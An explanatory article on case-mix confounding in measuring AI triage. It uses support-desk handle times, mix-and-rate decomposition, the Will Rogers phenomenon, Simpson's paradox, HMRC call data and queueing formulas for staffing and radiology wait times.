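# Case-mix confounding in measuring what deployed AI systems accomplish

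## How AI triage decides which work people receive

Case-mix confounding is the mistake of reading a difference in the cases people handled as a difference in how well they handled them. It is a risk wherever an AI system takes over part of the incoming work, because the part left to people is no longer a fair sample of the whole. Suppose, for example, that a company installs a customer support chatbot, and over the following months the average handle time of its staff (the time a person spends on one case, excluding the customer's wait) goes up. The increase alone doesn't show that the staff got slower, because they may now be handling different cases.

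Microsoft's *Contact centers*, a post for managers who buy call-handling bots, works through a sample of ten calls. The bot takes the short calls and leaves the long ones to the staff, so the staff's average call time rises even though no call takes longer than before. A manager who watches only that average may decide that the bot has failed. That mistake can be expensive. The post's author once calculated that, for one large customer, each second cut from the average was worth about $6 million a year.

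A trade article, ICMI's *AI Took the Easy Calls. Now Your Best Agents Are Leaving*, gives a hypothetical example of a desk that takes 100,000 calls a month, averaging six minutes each, until AI removes 60 percent of them. If the removed calls averaged three minutes, the remaining 40,000 already averaged ten and a half minutes before AI was introduced. ICMI gives no data for its claim that handle times are climbing wherever AI succeeds.

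Handle time may also go up because the company wants agents to spend longer on each problem. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, built a mathematical model of a help desk and found that adding a chatbot need not reduce staffing. Instead, the best policy may become for live agents to provide higher-quality service, working on a problem for longer before passing it to an expert. It is also possible that the staff really have slowed down. The average alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

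The *case mix* is the make-up of a set of cases by type, difficulty or risk. A *confounder* is a factor that differs between two groups and also affects the result, so its effect can be mistaken for the one being studied. At the support desk, the two groups are the calls that staff took before and after the chatbot arrived, and the confounder is the case mix.

*Triage* means sorting incoming cases to decide who or what handles them, and in what order. *Deflection* means ending a request in an automated channel, so that no person handles it. The *deflection rate* is the share of requests that end this way, whether or not they were solved, so a customer who gives up on the bot counts the same as one who got an answer. *Escalation* means passing a case to a person after the AI has begun to handle it. The *remaining caseload* consists of the cases that still reach people when an AI handles the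 others.

### Four ways of sorting

How far the remaining caseload differs from the original stream depends on who does the sorting and when.

**A classifier assigns the case before service.** Alibaba sorts this way on its shopping platform Taobao. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a randomised experiment there in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. The company labelled a chat AI-eligible if it concerned a standardised problem that the AI could in principle resolve alone, and AI-ineligible otherwise. Only 5.8 percent of chats were eligible. People receive the ineligible cases untouched, so the remaining caseload lacks exactly what the label picks out. (Even the full stream at Taobao was a remaining caseload of sorts, since an older rule-based chatbot had already dealt with some customers before any worker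 saw them.)

A classifier may select requests by a trait other than ease, such as frequency. BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs help desks for universities, told Dada and colleagues that it trains a chatbot on the most frequent requests first and adds complex or rare ones later. Frequent requests are often simple, but under this policy the chatbot can take over a common but fiddly request before a rare but trivial one.

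**The AI tries first and escalates.** Of 11,069 AI-eligible Taobao chats that the AI began under human supervision, it finished 35.0 percent without help. A monitoring algorithm escalated 44.1 percent because the problem exceeded the AI's capabilities and 8.6 percent because the customer showed frustration or doubt. In the other 12.3 percent, the human supervisor stepped in unprompted.

Escalated cases differ from those that went straight to a person because they are the ones the AI failed to handle, and because the customer has already sat through that failure. Wang and colleagues matched each escalated chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. Chats escalated for technical reasons lasted 19.1 percent longer than their matches, and those escalated for frustration lasted 40.8 percent longer. Customers whose chats were escalated for frustration were also 6 percentage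 points more likely to come back about the same problem within a week.

Duration is counted from the opening of the chat, so it includes the AI's unsuccessful attempt as well as the worker's time. The matching used twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but it could not account for whatever made the AI fail, which may have made the chat hard for anybody. The 40.8 percent probably reflects both harm done by the AI's attempt and difficulty that was already there, and the comparison cannot separate them.

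**The user or the worker chooses.** Many companies let customers choose between a bot and a live agent. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) surveyed 400 people about recent encounters with one or the other. Bots answered quickly but resolved only 34 to 42 percent of requests, compared with 79 to 87 percent for live agents. In paid experiments, participants then chose between a slow, certain channel and a fast one that might fail and send them to a second queue. They chose the fast channel less often than they would have if they had only been minimising their expected wait. They disliked the uncertainty and the transfers, and when waits were longer, knowing that the first server was a bot put them off further. Where customers have this choice, live agents presumably still receive easy requests from people who avoid the bot, so their caseload is easier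 than it would be if requests were sorted by difficulty.

Workers also choose which tasks to do with AI. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked software developers to submit tasks from their own projects and then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The study therefore had too few of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. Outside an experiment, the same preference would mean that the tasks people do without AI are largely ones where they expect it to help little.

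**The AI only reorders the queue.** Radiology departments use software that looks for urgent findings and alerts a clinician. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's rule for these products, *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), this software "does not remove cases from a reading queue". Radiologists still read every scan, so the case mix over a whole day stays the same, but the mix within any one hour changes because suspicious scans move to the front. The FDA lists delays in reviewing other patients' images among the risks of these alerts.

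### The threshold rule

None of these arrangements guarantees that each case goes to whoever would handle it better. Machine-learning researchers studying *algorithmic triage* have worked out what a rule with that aim would look like.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), an early study of AI triage, argues that people tend to overlook the decision of which cases to automate. Doctors and an AI graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The doctors' average error rate was about 5.5 percent and the AI's about 4 percent, but on about 5 percent of the images the doctors were less likely to err than the AI. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5 percent, partly because the AI's share of the grading freed more doctors to look at each remaining image.

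Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved what the best division is for any given AI. Write *x* for a case, *y* for its correct answer, *m(x)* for the AI's answer and *h* for the person's. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad a wrong answer is. People have time for at most a share *b* of all cases. The rule that makes the average loss as small as possible sends case *x* to a person when

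E[ℓ(*m(x)*, *y*) | *x*] − E[ℓ(*h*, *y*) | *x*] > *t*

and leaves it to the AI otherwise. The left side is the AI's expected loss on this case minus the person's, in other words what the organisation saves by using a person. If people have time for every case on which they would do better, the threshold *t* is zero. If they do not, *t* rises until the cases above it fit into the time available, so that people's scarce hours go to the cases where they save the most.

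The rule sorts work by comparative skill. For example, a support desk might receive four kinds of request in equal numbers but have enough staff time for only a quarter of all requests. The error rates in this example are invented, and the threshold is 5 percentage points.

| Request | AI's expected error | Person's expected error | AI minus person | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1% | 2% | −1 | AI |
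| Tariff with many clauses | 10% | 30% | −20 | AI |
| Vaguely worded complaint | 25% | 5% | +20 | Person |
| Disputed fraud claim | 40% | 38% | +2 | AI |

The fraud claim is the hardest request on the list for both the AI and the staff, but it stays with the AI because a person would hardly do better. The staff receive the vague complaint, which is difficult for the AI and easy for them. Under this rule, people therefore receive cases that are harder for the AI than for them, but not necessarily hard for them. These cases may not be slow to handle either, because the rule is based only on errors, not time.

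In practice, a system has to estimate both expected losses when a case arrives. Raghu and colleagues trained separate networks to predict the doctors' errors and the AI's. They also tried the simpler method of sending people the cases about which the AI is least certain. This worked better than using the AI alone, but not as well as sorting cases by the difference between the predicted errors. The table shows how that can happen. If the AI's uncertainty matches its error rates, a desk that sorts by uncertainty gives its staff the fraud claims, and the overall error rate is 18.5 percent. The threshold rule lowers it to 14 percent with the same staff time.

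### Three quantities

The invented desk also shows how easily a true figure can answer the wrong question. Before the AI arrived, people handled everything and erred on 18.75 percent of requests. Afterwards there are three error rates to report:

- Performance on the remaining caseload: staff err on 5 percent of the requests they handle.
- Performance on the AI's cases: the AI errs on 17 percent of the requests it handles.
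- The outcome for all arriving cases: 14 percent end in an error, whoever handled them.

The staff's error rate fell from 18.75 percent to 5 percent, although the staff did not get better at the work. The AI's error rate is more than three times theirs, but they would have erred on 23 percent of the requests it took. The only way to measure what the AI accomplished is to compare the error rate across all arriving cases with what it would have been for the same cases without the AI. Here, the AI lowered that rate by 4.75 percentage points.

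In the formula that Okati and colleagues minimise, the average loss over all cases is the AI's loss on its own cases plus people's loss on theirs, each weighted by its share of the total. An AI can therefore look worse by one measure while the whole system improves. In one of their simulations, a model trained to handle every case had an average loss of 0.0053 working alone and 0.0020 when people took the cases it was bad at. A model trained from the start to share the work learned to handle only part of the problem. It would score worse than the general model across all cases, but when people took the cases it couldn't handle, the average loss fell to 0.0009.

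The gap between the quantities can also be large in the field. At Taobao, chats that the AI finished alone were 64.6 percent shorter than matched chats handled by people. Across all chats, eligible or not, introducing the AI shortened the average by 3.2 percent, with no significant change in customer ratings or repeat contacts. Both figures are sound, but a company that budgeted on the 64.6 percent would greatly overestimate how much the AI would shorten its average chat.

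Counting every case is not enough if a study measures only a step towards the outcome that matters. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran a trial in five English hospital trusts in which an AI moved suspicious chest X-rays up the queue on randomly chosen days. Across 93,326 X-rays, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34.1. But the median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days with or without the AI, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly (44 days against 46). The researchers suspect that the hours saved were too few to matter when the hospitals had little capacity to arrange the next tests sooner.

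For labour, the outcome for all arriving cases is the total of human hours, and a deflection rate is a poor guide to it. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, an analysis of automated project reviews inside companies, gives the exact relation. Let *q* be the share of cases that people keep and φ the share of the original work those cases contained. Then

φ = *q* + Cov(*T*, *e(T)*) / *h*₀

where *T* is the time a case took before automation, *h*₀ is its mean, and *e(T)* is the probability that a case of that length goes to a person. If longer cases are likelier to go to people, the covariance is positive, and people keep a larger share of the work than of the cases. When the 20 percent of cases that people keep used to take twice the average time, they held 40 percent of the hours. If each of them now takes half as long again, perhaps because a failed AI attempt has to be untangled first,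 they use up 60 percent of the hours that all the cases once took.

Checking the AI's output, correcting its mistakes and maintaining it add more work. Canale calculates an example in which 140 full-time posts handled all the cases before automation, and people still handle about 23 percent of them afterwards. Depending on the assumptions about this extra work, the new arrangement needs anywhere from 44 to 169 posts. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they show that the share of cases automated does not determine whether the labour needed falls or rises.

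To correct the misleading average at the support desk, Microsoft proposes a "combined" handle time, which includes both the contacts that the bot completed and the calls that staff took. The averages before and after the bot's introduction then cover the same contacts, so comparing them is meaningful. But, as Microsoft concedes, a bot also attracts people who would never have phoned. Each of them lowers the combined average without saving any work.

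## Why averages move when the mix of cases changes

An average handle time depends on how long each kind of contact takes and on how common each kind is. Suppose a support desk sorts its contacts into *strata*, which are groups of cases alike in type, difficulty or risk (the singular is *stratum*). If stratum *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the contacts and has a mean handle time *mᵢ*, the overall mean is

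*M* = Σ *pᵢmᵢ*

The overall mean is the sum of each stratum's mean multiplied by its share of cases. It can change because handle times within the strata change, which is what managers usually have in mind, or because the shares change.

Take a desk with 1,000 contacts a month. Of these, 600 are routine and take 4 minutes each, and 400 are complex and take 12 minutes each. The mean is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 minutes. An AI then takes 500 of the routine contacts. The staff keep 100 routine contacts and all 400 complex ones, so their mean becomes 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4 minutes. That is a rise of 44 percent, although nobody is slower at anything. (The staff's total work falls, from 7,200 minutes to 5,200.)

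If the staff also get better at their jobs and finish complex contacts 10 percent faster, in 10.8 minutes, the mean is still 9.44 minutes, well above the original 7.2. A manager who kept 7.2 minutes as the target would be asking them, probably without knowing it, to cut almost a third off the original time of every contact, routine or complex.

The mean does not always rise. If the AI takes a share *d* of all contacts, and those contacts used to average *r* minutes, the rest average

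(*M* − *dr*) / (1 − *d*)

which is higher than *M* if *r* is below *M*, and lower if *r* is above it. An AI that took 300 of the complex contacts, and none of the routine ones, would lower the staff's mean to 5.1 minutes. They would seem to have speeded up.

### Splitting a change into mix and rate

If the desk records handle times by stratum, it can work out how much of a change comes from the mix. Each stratum contributes its share times its mean. Write *p*₀ and *m*₀ for one stratum's share and mean before the AI arrived, and *p*₁ and *m*₁ for the same quantities afterwards. Subtracting *p*₁*m*₀ and adding it back gives

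*p*₁*m*₁ − *p*₀*m*₀ = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*m*₀ + (*m*₁ − *m*₀)*p*₁

Here the change in share counts at the old handle time, and the change in handle time counts at the new share. But subtracting and adding *p*₀*m*₁ would have been just as valid:

*p*₁*m*₁ − *p*₀*m*₀ = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*m*₁ + (*m*₁ − *m*₀)*p*₀

Both equations are true, and they usually divide the change differently. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who wanted to compare death rates between populations of different ages, proposed a way to treat the two sides alike. Her formula, which Keiding and Clayton (2014) set out in their history of such methods, *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, amounts to averaging the two equations and adding up the strata:

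*M*₁ − *M*₀ = Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)(*m*₀ + *m*₁)/2 + Σ (*m*₁ − *m*₀)(*p*₀ + *p*₁)/2

The left-hand sum is the *mix part* of the change and the right-hand sum is the *rate part*. For the desk whose staff got faster at complex contacts, the calculation, in minutes, is:

| Stratum | Share | Handle time | Mix part | Rate part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% → 20% | 4 → 4 | −0.4 × 4 = −1.60 | 0 |
| Complex | 40% → 80% | 12 → 10.8 | 0.4 × 11.4 = +4.56 | −1.2 × 0.6 = −0.72 |
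| Total | | | +2.96 | −0.72 |

The mean rose by 2.24 minutes. The change in mix added 2.96, and the staff's improvement took off 0.72.

The apparent size of the improvement, however, depends on the weights. The staff save 1.2 minutes on each of 400 complex contacts, or 480 minutes a month. That is 0.96 minutes per contact over the 500 they handle now, or 0.48 over the 1,000 they used to handle. The figure of 0.72 is the saving per contact on a caseload that is 60 percent complex, a mix the desk never had, halfway between the old one and the new. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) points out that the rate part for death rates is likewise the difference between two rates recalculated on the average age structure.

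Researchers use different versions. *Decomposing Wage Stagnation* (2026) uses averaged weights to separate changes in who is working from changes in what each type of worker earns. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes the one-sided version, which measures the mix change at the old rates and the rate change at the new mix. For the support desk, this gives +3.20 and −0.96. A third option is to measure both changes from the old situation and report what is left over as an *interaction*, which here gives +3.20, −0.48 and −0.48. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does this in its main analysis, then repeats it with averaged weights and finds a consistent pattern. The support desk results are also consistent, with a positive mix change and a negative rate change in every version. For a manager who wants to know how large the improvement is on today's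 contacts, the relevant figure is 0.96.

More seriously, a single rate part can hide opposite changes. If the staff got 10 percent faster at complex contacts but routine ones slowed from 4 minutes to 5.8, the two changes would cancel and the rate part would be zero. Kitagawa warned in a later paper, quoted by Keiding and Clayton, that no single summary can replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates.

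The strata also have to be fine enough to show changes in mix. Suppose the 400 complex contacts are really 200 that take 8 minutes and 200 that take 16, and the AI takes over 100 of the 8-minute ones. The mean for the remaining complex contacts rises from 12 minutes to 13.3. A desk with only one "complex" category would attribute the increase to slower staff because it couldn't see the mix change within that category.

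Coarse strata can reverse a conclusion. Keiding and Clayton reproduce an example from 1882 in which the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard asked whether doctors died younger than other men. The records included 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. Based on national death rates for men of the same ages, the expected number was 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many of the doctors lived in Copenhagen, where death rates were high. With separate rates for the capital, provincial towns and countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and the doctors looked healthy. Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changes the result. A support desk can try the same check until its strata hold too few contacts to give steady averages.

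### Longer calls at the UK tax office

Often the figures by stratum don't exist. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has for years tried to move simple queries from its phone lines to its online services. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the UK Parliament, reports in *Customer service* (2024) that HMRC's advisers answered 26.3 million calls in 2019–20 and 20.5 million in 2022–23. Over the same period, the mean handle time rose from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds. Advisers answered 22 percent fewer calls but spent only 6 percent fewer hours on them.

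Mix alone could explain this if the later calls were simply the earlier ones with 5.8 million removed, but the removed calls would have to be very short. Calls took about 300 million minutes in the earlier year and 283 million in the later one, so the removed calls would have taken about 17 million minutes, or just under 3 minutes each. HMRC includes writing notes and other follow-up work in handle time, and conversation made up only 62 percent of it in 2022–23. At that proportion, a 3-minute call would have involved less than 2 minutes of talking.

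Some queries may be that quick, such as checking a tax code. But if the missing calls averaged 6 minutes, their removal would explain only about 1.5 of the 2.4 extra minutes, and something else must have lengthened the remaining calls by nearly a minute. The National Audit Office mentions several possible causes besides the loss of simple queries: advisers may have become less efficient, callers may have raised more issues once they got through, and people's tax affairs have become more complex. Growing complexity is also a change in mix, although automation didn't cause it.

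For the following year, estimates scaled up from eleven months of data put the answered calls at 16.3 million, with a mean of 15 minutes 4 seconds. For mix alone to explain that further rise, the calls that disappeared would have had to average nearly 9 minutes, which is much easier to believe. These figures don't show how much slower the advisers became, if they did at all, and HMRC recorded and categorised calls inconsistently over these years. To separate the effect of mix from any slowing by advisers, HMRC would need handle times for each type of query in each year.

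### The Will Rogers phenomenon

When a company publishes separate success rates for its AI and its staff, moving cases between them changes both rates, which can rise or fall together. Doctors encountered this problem in cancer statistics.

Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Doctors assign each patient a stage based on the tumour and how far it has spread. Six-month survival was higher for the 1977 patients in each of the three main stages. However, these patients had been examined with new kinds of imaging, which revealed metastases (secondary tumours) that would have gone unnoticed in the 1950s. Many patients who would once have been placed in a "good" stage were therefore placed in a "bad" one. Their outlook was worse than that of the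 other patients in the good stage but better than that of the patients already in the bad stage, so moving them raised survival in both stages without lengthening anyone's life.

Survival among all patients together was also higher in 1977, which restaging cannot explain. Part of the reason was that the 1977 patients had a better outlook when they entered the count, as the older diagnostic data showed. When Feinstein and colleagues classified both groups by their symptoms, which new scanners could not alter, survival was similar. The Will Rogers phenomenon is named after a joke, usually credited to the comedian, that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.

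The phenomenon still complicates judgments of how well hospitals perform. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* examines a standard for how thoroughly surgeons check lymph nodes in lung cancer operations. Checking more nodes reveals more hidden spread, which moves patients from the node-negative to the node-positive group and raises the survival rate in both. Studies that sort patients by stage will therefore link thorough checking with better survival even if it helps no patient, and that link is then used to justify the standard. Studies of survival across all patients don't have this problem.

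The same thing happens as an AI takes on more work, except that both scores tend to fall. Suppose a company has 100 easy cases, 100 middling ones and 100 hard ones. At first the AI handles only the easy cases and succeeds on 98 percent of them. People handle the rest, succeeding on 80 percent of the middling cases and 60 percent of the hard ones, so their score is 70 percent. Then the AI improves enough to succeed on 85 percent of the middling cases, and the company gives it those as well.

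| Who handles the middling cases | AI's score | People's score | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, succeeding on 80% | 98% | 70% | 79.3% |
| AI, succeeding on 85% | 91.5% | 60% | 81% |
| AI, succeeding on only 75% | 86.5% | 60% | 77.7% |

The AI's score falls by 6.5 points and the people's by 10, even though the company solves more of its customers' problems than before. Both scores fall because the middling cases that moved from people to the AI are harder than the AI's usual work and easier than the people's. This is usually true of the cases that move when an AI starts with easy ones and gradually takes on harder ones.

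In the last row, the AI is worse than people at the middling cases, so giving them to the AI was a mistake. Both scores fall here too, so you can't tell from their direction whether the change was good. The scores also create a bad incentive. A manager judged on them could raise both by giving the middling cases back to people, even when the AI handles those cases better.

### Simpson's paradox

*Simpson's paradox* occurs when a comparison comes out one way within every subgroup and the other way when the subgroups are combined. A well-known example compares two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a procedure that removes the stone through a small puncture.

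| Stones | Open surgery succeeded | Puncture procedure succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than the other treatment on both small and large stones, but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat. A mild imbalance in stone size between the two groups would not have reversed the result. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* uses these figures to explain that the reversal depends on stone size affecting the outcome more than the treatment appears to. Success rates differed by 16 percentage points between small and large stones, but by only 5 between the two treatments.

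If the support desk's staff become 10 percent faster at routine contacts too, the result is a complete Simpson's paradox. They then take 3.6 minutes over a routine contact and 10.8 over a complex one, but their mean rises to 9.36 minutes, so they are faster than before at every type of contact and slower on average. This effect and the Will Rogers phenomenon both come from the formula for the mean, but here the types of contact stay the same and their shares change, whereas in the Will Rogers phenomenon cases move from one group to another.

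Sometimes the combined figures are right and the figures by stratum mislead. Keiding and Clayton find this point in Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, which gave one table of numbers two meanings. In the first, the table described a medical treatment, its outcome and the patients' sex, and the sensible comparison was within each sex. In the second, it described a pack of cards that a baby had played with. The baby liked red cards and court cards, so those had become dirtier. Colour was associated with being a court card among the clean cards and among the dirty ones, but not in the pack as a whole. Here the combined table was right, because dirt was a consequence of what was on the card. An analyst estimating a treatment's effect may hold causes of the outcome fixed, but should not hold consequences of the treatment fixed.

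At a support desk, this matters when staff record the type of contact after dealing with it. Suppose the AI resolves 500 of the 600 routine contacts, as before, and passes the other 100 to staff. This time it has confused 50 of those 100 customers so badly that their contacts take 12 minutes each, and staff label those contacts complex. The mean is now 11.2 minutes, 4 more than before the AI arrived. With the staff's labels, the decomposition attributes all 4 minutes to mix. With each contact's original type, it attributes 2.4 minutes to mix and 1.6 to longer handling, which is the harm the AI did. The escalated chats at Taobao lasted longer than similar chats that people handled from the start, which suggests that this is a realistic worry. It would be safer to base the label on something fixed before the AI replied, such as the customer's first message.

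### Staff who seem to get worse every year

Companies often extend an AI's work in stages, and each stage changes the mix of cases again. Suppose a desk handles five equal groups of cases, from easy to hard, and its staff's success rates on them stay fixed at 95, 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent. Each year the AI improves enough on one more group to exceed the staff's success rate by 2 percentage points, and it takes over that group.

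| Year | Groups the AI handles | AI's score | Staff's score | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 79% | 79% |
| 1 | 1 | 97% | 75% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 94.5% | 70% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 90.3% | 65% | 80.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 85.8% | 60% | 80.6% |

The AI can do more each year and the service keeps improving, yet the AI's column looks like a decline. Anyone who saw only the staff's column would also conclude that the staff had been getting worse for four years.

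With handle times, the apparent decline can also speed up. If the AI at the original desk takes 100 more routine contacts each year, the staff's mean goes from 7.2 minutes to 7.6, 8.0, 8.6, 9.3, 10.4 and finally 12. The last step adds more than four times as much as the first. When people still handle a share *q* of all contacts, with mean *M*, and the AI takes a further share δ with mean *r*, their mean rises by

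δ(*M* − *r*) / (*q* − δ)

The AI's gain is the same size each year, but it comes out of a shrinking caseload, and the gap between the remaining contacts and the routine ones widens.

HMRC has already reached the part of this curve where small gains matter. *HMRC is taking longer to respond to post*, from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, puts the digital share of customer interactions at 76.2 percent in 2024–25. HMRC reports 78.0 percent for 2025–26, counting digital and automated channels together, and aims for at least 90 percent by 2029–30. If total interactions stayed the same, the rise of 1.8 points would have removed about 8 percent of the work outside those channels, and reaching 90 percent would remove more than half of what is left. HMRC expects the customers who still need an adviser to include vulnerable people and those with complex queries, so its mean handle time may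 well keep rising even if its advisers work as fast as ever.

Microsoft proposes accounting for changes in customer behaviour by resetting the baseline for its combined average from time to time. A desk could do the same with the staff's own handle time, which would stop managers from comparing this year's staff with a caseload from several years ago. However, the drift would start again as soon as the AI took more work, and if the staff really had slowed down before the reset, the new baseline would make their slower pace the standard. A baseline for each stratum would avoid both problems, since a routine contact at the original desk still takes 4 minutes and a complex one 12, however many the AI handles.

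## What AI triage does to workload and waiting times

A support desk's staffing needs and waiting times depend on how much work arrives, not just on the number of contacts.

### Offered load

The *offered load* is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean handle time. It is the average number of workers that the incoming work keeps busy. Suppose the support desk from the previous section receives 100 contacts an hour, with the same mean handle time of 7.2 minutes. That is 720 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 12 agents continuously busy. If the AI takes 50 of the routine contacts each hour, the other 50 have a mean handle time of 10.4 minutes and require 520 minutes of work. The offered load falls to 8.67, so removing 50 percent of the contacts removes only 28 percent of the work.

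A desk needs more agents than its offered load, because contacts arrive irregularly and agents cannot use idle time from a lull to handle the next rush. *Utilisation* is the share of their time that agents spend on contacts, or the offered load divided by the number of agents. If the desk had 15 agents before the AI arrived, their utilisation was 80 percent. A manager who halved the team because contacts had halved would keep 8. Those 8 could finish about 46 contacts an hour while 50 arrived, so the queue would grow by nearly 4 an hour until customers gave up.

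Call centres commonly work out their staffing with the *Erlang C* formula, which comes from the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges in the 1910s. It assumes that contacts arrive at random around a steady average rate, that nobody hangs up, and that handle times follow an exponential distribution, with many short contacts and a few very long ones. For offered load *a* and *c* agents, the probability that a customer has to wait is

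*C* = *X* / (*X* + Σ *aᵏ*/*k*!), where *X* = (*aᶜ*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

and the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *c* − 1. If the mean handle time is *h*, the mean wait over all customers, including those who get through at once, is

*W* = *C* × *h* / (*c* − *a*)

The bottom of this fraction is the team's spare capacity. As it approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

| Agents | Mean wait before the AI | Mean wait after the AI |
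|---|---|---|
| 15 | 46 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 14 | 1 min 44 s | 8 seconds |
| 13 | 5 min 4 s | 18 seconds |
| 12 | No limit | 41 seconds |
| 11 | No limit | 1 min 37 s |
| 10 | No limit | 4 min 29 s |
| 9 | No limit | 27 min 20 s |
| 8 | No limit | No limit |

The desk needs 12 agents to keep customers waiting no longer than before, so deflecting half of the contacts has saved 3 of the 15 posts. The waits at the bottom of the table are longer than a real desk would record, because customers hang up, but the desk then loses some of their contacts.

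### Longer contacts make longer queues

Erlang C assumes one particular pattern of handle times. For a single server, the *Pollaczek–Khinchine formula* gives the mean wait for any pattern, as long as arrivals are random and the server takes customers in order:

*W* = λ E[*S*²] / 2(1 − ρ)

Here λ is the arrival rate, ρ is the utilisation, and E[*S*²] is the average of the squared handle time. Squaring gives extra weight to long contacts. A customer is more likely to arrive during a long contact than a short one, and then waits longer for it to end.

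An agent with a private queue who receives a fifteenth of the desk's original stream gets 6.7 contacts an hour. If routine contacts take exactly 4 minutes and complex ones exactly 12, the agent is busy 80 percent of the time, the average squared handle time is 67.2 square minutes, and customers wait 18.7 minutes on average. When the AI takes its half of the contacts, the agent is busy 58 percent of the time and the average wait falls to 7.8 minutes.

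An employer that doesn't want to pay for so much idle time may cut the number of agents until each is again busy 80 percent of the time. This agent then receives 4.6 contacts an hour, and the mean wait is 22.8 minutes. That is 22 percent longer than before the AI, although the agent is no busier, because the remaining contacts take longer. The mean handle time rose 44 percent, but the wait rose less because four in five of the remaining contacts are complex, which makes them more alike in length. Without this greater similarity, the mean wait would have reached 27 minutes.

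### Smaller teams lose the benefit of pooling

When each agent has a private queue, some customers wait for a busy agent while another agent sits idle. A shared queue avoids this because any free agent can take the next customer. Under the Erlang C assumptions, if 15 agents were each busy 80 percent of the time, customers would wait an average of 28.8 minutes with private queues and 46 seconds with one shared queue.

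This benefit, called *pooling*, is smaller for a smaller team. After the AI arrives, the 11 agents would be busy 79 percent of the time, about as busy as the original 15 were, but the mean wait would be 97 seconds instead of 46. If contacts still took 7.2 minutes and enough arrived to keep the 11 agents equally busy, the wait would be 67 seconds. So the smaller team adds 21 seconds to the wait, and the longer contacts add another 30.

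A company can also lose pooling by reorganising, for instance by setting up a separate team for customers the chatbot couldn't help. If it splits the desk's 12 remaining agents into two teams of 6 and divides the work equally between them, the mean wait rises from 41 seconds to 2 minutes 20 seconds. A manager who compared only the waits before and after the company introduced the AI could easily blame the AI for the longer wait.

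### When the AI only changes the order

Radiology triage software changes which patients wait, but not the total workload, since radiologists still read every scan. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration built a queueing model to calculate the effect on waiting in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), and developed it further in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (2024).

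The inputs are the arrival rate of scans, the number of radiologists, their reading times, the share of patients with the disease, and the AI's sensitivity and specificity. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased scans that the AI flags, and *specificity* is the share of disease-free scans that it leaves unflagged. The researchers took typical values for both from the FDA's summaries for 82 products, which average 95 percent sensitivity and 89 percent specificity.

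Scans fall into three priority classes. Interrupting cases, such as a scan that an emergency doctor asks to have read immediately, have the highest priority. Scans that the AI has flagged come second, and all others come last. Within each class, radiologists read scans in order of arrival. When a higher-priority scan arrives, the radiologist stops reading the current one and returns to it later. The researchers know that some radiologists would rather finish the current scan first, but assuming that they switch immediately gives the AI its greatest possible benefit.

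In the simplest version there is one radiologist, no interrupting cases, and a mean reading time *T* that is the same for diseased and healthy patients. Without the AI, every scan waits *T*ρ/(1 − ρ) on average. If ρ₊ is the share of the radiologist's time that flagged scans take up, the mean waits with the AI are

flagged scans: *T*ρ₊ / (1 − ρ₊)

other scans: *T* / ((1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)) − *T*

Flagged scans wait only for each other, so the rest of the queue makes no difference to them. The other scans wait for everything. (Their figure includes the time they spend half-read while the radiologist attends to a flagged one.)

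Suppose that 10 percent of patients have the disease and a scan takes 10 minutes to read. With typical accuracy, the AI flags 19.4 percent of scans, and slightly more than half of those are false alarms. The formulas then give these waits, in minutes:

| Radiologist's utilisation | Every scan, without AI | Flagged scans | Other scans | Average saving for diseased patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
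| 50% | 10 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.4 |
| 80% | 40 | 1.8 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| 90% | 90 | 2.1 | 111.2 | 82.4 |

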